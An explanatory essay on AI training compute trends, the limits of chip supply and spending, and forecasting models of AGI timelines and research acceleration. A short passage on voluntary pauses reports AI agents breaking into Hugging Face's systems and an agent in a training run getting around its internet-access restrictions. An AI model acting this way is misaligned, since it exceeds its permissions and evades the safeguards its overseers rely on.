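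Once the leading companies use most of the chips, growth in their compute has to slow towards that of the total supply. A tenfold increase in compute takes 20 months at fourfold annual growth and 30 months at 2.5-fold. A company could delay the slowdown in its training runs by giving the biggest run a larger share of its chips, but only once.

The alternative is for the whole industry to speed up, which would be very expensive. Spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of the world's output. That is as much as OpenAI thought in 2018 that the world spent on all hardware. Even if chips keep improving at their recent rate, spending would have to rise about 2.7-fold a year to sustain fourfold growth. At that rate, $1 trillion in 2027 would become nearly $20 trillion in 2030. Epoch AI thinks this is possible only if AI greatly accelerates economic growth.

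Forecasters differ on how sharp the slowdown would be. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* considers it feasible for current trends to continue until 2030, and lists investor sentiment, regulation, chips and energy among the most likely reasons they might not. *Slowdown After 2028* predicts that compute will grow three to four times more slowly starting sometime between 2027 and 2029. At that rate, as much progress as in the six years after ChatGPT's release would take 20 to 25 years. Neither predicts that growth will stop. Even with constant spending, companies would keep adding chips, and each new generation would provide more computing power for the same money.

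### Pauses by choice

Developers can also stop training while they still have chips, power and money. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. It also held back its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had suspended some higher-risk training for several weeks.

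OpenAI announced a broader pause in September, after an agent in a training run got around restrictions on its internet access. It covered other training, testing and use of OpenAI's most capable models wherever they had access to outside tools. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards, so the pause had no fixed length when it began.

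Short pauses hardly affect the trend. If computing power grows fivefold a year, a two-week delay makes a training run about 6% smaller than it would otherwise have been, and a six-month delay makes it less than half the size. Chip deliveries can continue during a pause, so a developer may resume with more hardware than it had before.

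## Whether fast compute growth makes advanced AI nearer

Training compute has grown several-fold a year for more than a decade, and physical limits may allow that to continue until about 2030. Whether this growth makes advanced AI closer than people had thought depends on how much progress each increase in compute produces. Soon after OpenAI published its trend, two interpretations of the same figures led to opposite conclusions.

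### Two readings of OpenAI's trend

OpenAI observed that more compute predictably improved performance in many areas of AI. If that continued, and the largest experiments kept growing about tenfold a year, systems could soon be far more capable than those of 2018. OpenAI gave no date and admitted that past trends could not show what would happen. It argued that even a reasonable chance of rapid progress made it urgent to work on the safety and misuse of AI. In 2019 it added that governments should consider more funding for academic research, because some AI research was becoming expensive.

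In *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, a guest post for AI Impacts revised in February 2019, Ben Garfinkel pointed out that the figures could instead suggest that advanced AI is further away. People who had underestimated how fast compute was growing must have overestimated how much progress each unit of compute produced. They must also have overestimated how long the growth could last, since it would soon become unaffordable. If compute was a main driver of progress, as OpenAI supposed, progress would slow when compute growth did, and AI would be less advanced by then than people had hoped.

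Garfinkel thought this was the usual way to read such figures. In drug research, for example, spending has grown exponentially while new drugs have appeared at a steady rate, and the industry considers that worrying. He wanted a clear reason for treating AI differently.

### When each reading holds

A simple model with invented numbers shows the source of the disagreement. Suppose AI gained 36 points on some scale of ability in six years, and every doubling of compute adds the same number of points. A forecaster who assumes compute followed Moore's law would count three doublings and conclude that each added 12 points. OpenAI's figures show about 18 doublings, so each would have added only 2 points.

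Suppose also that advanced AI needs another 60 points. At 6 points a year, the forecaster had expected it in ten years. That forecast still holds if compute keeps doubling three times a year, because the pace of progress hasn't changed. But if fast growth lasts only four more years and compute then returns to Moore's law, those four years add 24 points and the other 36 points take 36 years, at 1 point a year.

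A forecaster who starts from an estimate of the compute that advanced AI needs, perhaps based on the brain, gets a different result.

| Belief before seeing OpenAI's figures | Wait expected at first | Wait if fast growth continues | Wait if fast growth lasts four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI needs 60 more points | 10 years | 10 years | 40 years |
| Advanced AI needs 30 more doublings | 60 years | 10 years | 40 years |
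| Advanced AI needs 12 more doublings | 24 years | 4 years | 4 years |

The first two forecasters reach the same dates, because gaining 60 points at 2 points per doubling takes 30 doublings. If growth slows after four years, one of them moves the date 30 years later and the other moves it 20 years earlier. People who already had a view about how much compute advanced AI needs would therefore expect it sooner after seeing OpenAI's figures, but people who were extrapolating from past results would not.

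Garfinkel accepted that an argument of the second kind could work. It would need an estimate of the required compute that did not depend on recent progress, growth that lasted long enough to reach that amount, and a good reason to think that much compute would be nearly enough. He found it very hard to make all three parts convincing. The 12 doublings in the last row would take compute from AlphaGo Zero's level to about Carey's childhood milestone. Grok 4 came close to that milestone in 2025 but still lacked many abilities of an 18-year-old, so Garfinkel's doubts were reasonable.

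In the model, all progress comes from compute. If half of it had come from better methods, and methods kept improving at the same pace, the first forecaster's wait after a slowdown would be about 14 years instead of 40.

Growth in the largest experiments did slow soon after 2018, but progress did not. GPT-3 used less than twice as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, yet it could write, translate and answer questions, while AlphaGo Zero could only play Go. How much progress comes from doubling compute depends on what developers train, and estimates based on image recognition and board games were a poor guide to language models. This counts against Garfinkel's forecast, but it also gives little support to OpenAI's reading, because the gain came while the compute record hardly rose.

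### Carey's comparison

As a rough check on AGI forecasts, Carey suggested asking whether AGI was as close to AlphaGo Zero as AlphaGo Zero was to AlexNet, in some combination of ability, compute and research. Anyone who thought the gap was wider should expect AGI to take more than six years, arriving after mid-2024.

That lower limit was right, since no system available in mid-2024 could handle as wide a range of problems as a person. A year later, training compute had still not grown as much since AlphaGo Zero as it had between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero. Grok 4 used about 3,000 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, which is nearly 12 doublings, compared with 18 in the earlier period. At fivefold growth a year, training runs would reach the remaining six or so doublings in 2028.

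The gap in ability between AlphaGo Zero and the leading systems of 2026 already looks wider than the gap between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero. AlexNet could label photographs and AlphaGo Zero could master one game, whereas the leading systems of 2026 do a large share of the programming at the companies that make them. Cunningham and colleagues report a comparison in which Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, made better AI research decisions than people 64% of the time. They also think such systems may remain weaker at finding the breakthroughs that would let models learn efficiently in unfamiliar settings. By this measure, Carey's check was useful against predictions that AGI would come very soon, but it can't show when AGI will come.

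### Davidson's compute-centred model

Cotra's biological anchors report estimated when advanced AI would arrive but left out how AI might help develop better AI. Tom Davidson added this in *What a compute-centric framework says about takeoff speeds* (2023), a report for Open Philanthropy. He asked how long it would take to go from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them.

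Davidson measured the distance in effective compute:

effective compute = quality of algorithms × computation per dollar × dollars spent

His best guess was that the more capable AI would need 10,000 times as much effective compute, though he thought anything from 10 times to 100 million times was plausible. In a simple calculation that assumed no help from AI, effective compute grew about fivefold a year at first, then 2.5-fold a year once developers could no longer take a larger share of the world's chips. At those rates, crossing the 10,000-fold gap took about eight years.

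Adding more bottlenecks lengthened this to 12 years, and letting AI take over part of the research and the wider economy shortened it to five. When Davidson varied all his assumptions at random, the median was three years, with a tenth of results below ten months and a tenth above 12 years. The median date for AGI was 2043, ten years earlier than in Cotra's framework with the same compute requirements.

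Effective compute has grown faster than Davidson assumed. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) puts the rate at about tenfold a year, which it calls conservative. Davidson's median estimate of the compute needed for AGI was 10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. If algorithms have improved threefold a year since 2020, Grok 4's training was equivalent to about 10^29 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, and tenfold annual growth would reach 10^36 FLOP by about 2032.

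This calculation is no more reliable than the figure of 10^36, which was a guess. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, objects that such models assume, rather than demonstrate, a link between compute and AGI. The results of Davidson's model also depend mostly on how fast AI automates research and how far that can go, which are similarly uncertain. According to the review, nobody has systematically replicated or stress-tested his model or Cotra's.

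### What a compute slowdown would do to task lengths

To avoid guessing how much compute AGI needs, more recent work extrapolates a measured ability. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do the software tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon of the leading models doubled about every seven months.

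Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, asked what would happen to this trend if compute grew more slowly. In their model, a longer horizon comes from more training compute or better algorithms, and better algorithms come only from experiments, which also need compute. Total R&D compute and the time horizon had both grown at steady rates, so they derived a simple rule:

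future horizon growth = future compute growth × (past horizon growth ÷ past compute growth)

Growth here is measured in doublings a year, so a fall from fourfold to twofold a year halves compute growth. The horizon would then double every 14 months instead of every seven, and would take about five years instead of two and a half to grow from eight hours to a working month.

Under the rule, a given percentage increase in compute lengthens the horizon by the same percentage at every scale. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family share the same methods but differ in compute. Increasing compute tenfold lengthened the horizon about 2.8-fold, and a single slope for all the models explained about 91% of the variation. The gains levelled off somewhat for the largest models, so Whitfill and colleagues did not consider the test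 decisive.

Under OpenAI's own spending plans, in which growth slows from about 2028, the rule implies that the horizon would reach one month in 2033 instead of 2029. For tasks that a model completes 80% of the time, it would reach one month seven years later than on the old trend. The delay is longer for this harder standard because models have further to go after the slowdown begins. Including researchers as a separate factor in the forecasting model hardly changed the result, since halving compute growth still reduced horizon growth by about 45%. Allowing for the levelling off made the delays longer. The plans date from September 2025, before the revenue surge of 2026, so any slowdown may come later than they imply.

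Soon after this forecast, METR revised its measurements. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a forum post from early 2026, calculates from the new data that the horizon had doubled about every three and a half months since 2024. Compute growth had not sped up to match, so the fixed relation between the two no longer held. After two years at the faster pace, horizons were about ten times as long as they would have been on the old trend.

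The post attributes much of this to the cheap early expansion of reinforcement learning. It predicts that the old pace will return in 2026 or 2027, when this kind of training takes up a sizeable share of spending, but still gives a median estimate of three years until AGI. Another post, *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, predicts that cost will slow growth after companies build 5-gigawatt sites. It estimates that one such site would cost $200 billion, the amount Carey took as the US government's limit for a single experiment. These are individual opinions, but they show that a person can expect both a slowdown and AGI within a few years.

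### Whether better methods need more compute

The effect of a slowdown in compute growth depends on how fast algorithms improve. Suppose compute grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, and compute growth then falls to twofold a year. The table shows how long effective compute would take to grow 1,000-fold.

| What happens to efficiency | Growth in effective compute per year | Time for 1,000-fold growth |
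|---|---|---|
| No slowdown in compute or efficiency | 15× | 2.6 years |
| Efficiency still grows threefold a year | 6× | 3.9 years |
| Efficiency slows in proportion to compute | 3.2× | 5.9 years |
| Efficiency stops improving | 2× | 10 years |

Evidence from inventions favours the second row. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 pre-training improvements that the developers of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 had used. He estimated the compute used for the experiments in each original paper. About half of the improvements would have been possible with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, a 2019 language model, or with only eight H100 GPUs. Nine needed almost no computation because they were faster ways to do the same arithmetic.

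The compute used in experiments for the other innovations grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, experiments for a typical innovation in 2028 will take about 10^24 FLOP and the equivalent of 1,000 H100s. OpenAI already had the equivalent of more than 1 million H100s at the end of 2025, so leading companies could run such experiments even if compute growth slowed sharply.

Barnett's figures leave out failed experiments and most later tests at full scale, which may use most of companies' research compute. They cover only published work on pre-training, and a small improvement counts as much as a large one.

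An idea can also take little compute to find but a lot to be useful. Barnett estimates that all the experiments in the original transformer paper took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, but the transformer's advantage over older designs grew with scale. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that growing compute budgets, rather than a steady supply of new ideas, may explain much of the measured progress in algorithms. If so, slower compute growth would move the outcome towards the third row even if researchers kept finding ideas at the same rate.

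Separating the two possibilities requires comparing old and new methods at several very different scales. Ho and colleagues considered doing this in their work on capability scores but had too few suitable frontier models. Until someone does, forecasts that assume algorithms improve at a fixed rate probably understate the effect of a compute slowdown.

### Why some forecasters expect acceleration

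Forecasters who expect progress to speed up usually argue that AI systems will do more of the research. Capability could then grow faster even if companies stopped adding chips and staff. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 some AI system will be able to build its own successor without help.

Building a successor would not be enough to make progress accelerate, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last. Cunningham and colleagues express the condition as a product:

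return to research × extra research effort per index point × index points gained per 2.7-fold rise in efficiency > 1

Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index. They set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort had both grown about threefold a year. They estimate the last term at 6.5, so each additional point on the index must raise research effort by at least 15%. Anthropic's staff reported that AI had made them four times as productive, while its models had gained 16 points over roughly the same period. That works out at 9% a point, below the 15% required. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff probably exaggerated, but they also think the effect is growing.

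The conclusion depends on how fast algorithms improve. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate of tenfold a year. At that rate, if research effort still grew threefold, the required 15% would fall to about 7%, and the reported 9% would be enough.

Karthik Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* argues that an intelligence explosion requires two kinds of progress. AI must learn to do a growing share of research tasks, and it must do more work per unit of compute on the tasks it can already do. In his model, progress accelerates with fixed compute and staff if the returns to both kinds exceed 1. He estimates a return of 3.45 for the first and 1.07 for the second, with wide margins of error, and both exceed 1 in 49% of his simulations.

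The assumption about experiments, which is not tested in either model, matters more than that percentage. Tadepalli leaves out any shortage of compute for experiments, while Whitfill and colleagues assume that experiments are the only input to better algorithms, which rules out this kind of acceleration.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) takes a position between these views. Its model assumes that compute doubles every six months and that quadrupling compute doubles the pace of research, so compute growth alone doubles the pace every year. The model also assumes that better AI makes research ten times as fast, with the same amount of compute, between the point where AI automates programming for machine learning and the point where it surpasses human scientists in every field. If compute doubled once a year instead, compute growth alone would take two years to double the pace of research,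 but the contribution from better AI would remain.

Better judgement about which experiments to run could also get more out of scarce compute. *TasteVal* (2026) measures how well AI systems choose experiments compared with human experts. Since GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, each 4.6-point gain on the capability index has doubled the value of a given amount of experimental compute. This increase of about 15% per point is close to the threshold that Cunningham and colleagues calculated. But the full increase applies only if AI directs all the experiments and if choices at a real company improve as fast as they do on the test.

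General forecasts made before most of this work were more cautious. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a pilot study in which participants estimated the chance that AI would make as much progress in two years as it did from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20% among experts on AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting many kinds of events.

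### What would favour either side

The clearest test would be a lasting slowdown in compute growth at a leading company. If growth in its R&D compute halved and its models' time horizons began taking twice as long to double, the result would support Whitfill and colleagues' argument. Steady progress despite the slowdown would suggest that better methods, or AI doing research, had compensated for it. OpenAI's plans imply such a slowdown around 2028, but outsiders would need figures on research compute that companies now rarely publish.

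The effects of reinforcement learning should be visible sooner. If the gains since 2024 were a temporary benefit of expanding it while it used little compute, time horizons should go back to doubling about every seven months, and growth in the capability index should slow from about 15 points a year to nearer its earlier 8. The index's growth had not slowed by June 2026.

Better measurements of algorithmic progress would help most in predicting acceleration. Tadepalli finds that knowing the rate of algorithmic progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty in his result, more than knowing all his other inputs together. Acceleration never occurs in the 20% of his simulations where efficiency improves most slowly, but it occurs in 85% of those in the fastest 20%. Measurements at a fixed amount of training compute would be especially useful, because they would show whether methods still improve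 when training runs don't grow.

Revenue affects how long companies can keep buying compute. You and Bye describe a loop in which better models bring in more money, which pays for the compute to build still better models. Combined revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic nearly doubled in the first quarter of 2026 and then took about four months to double again, but the dates are too uncertain to establish that growth had slowed. Revenue could also rise because more customers adopt existing models, so it could keep growing for a while after progress in AI had slowed.
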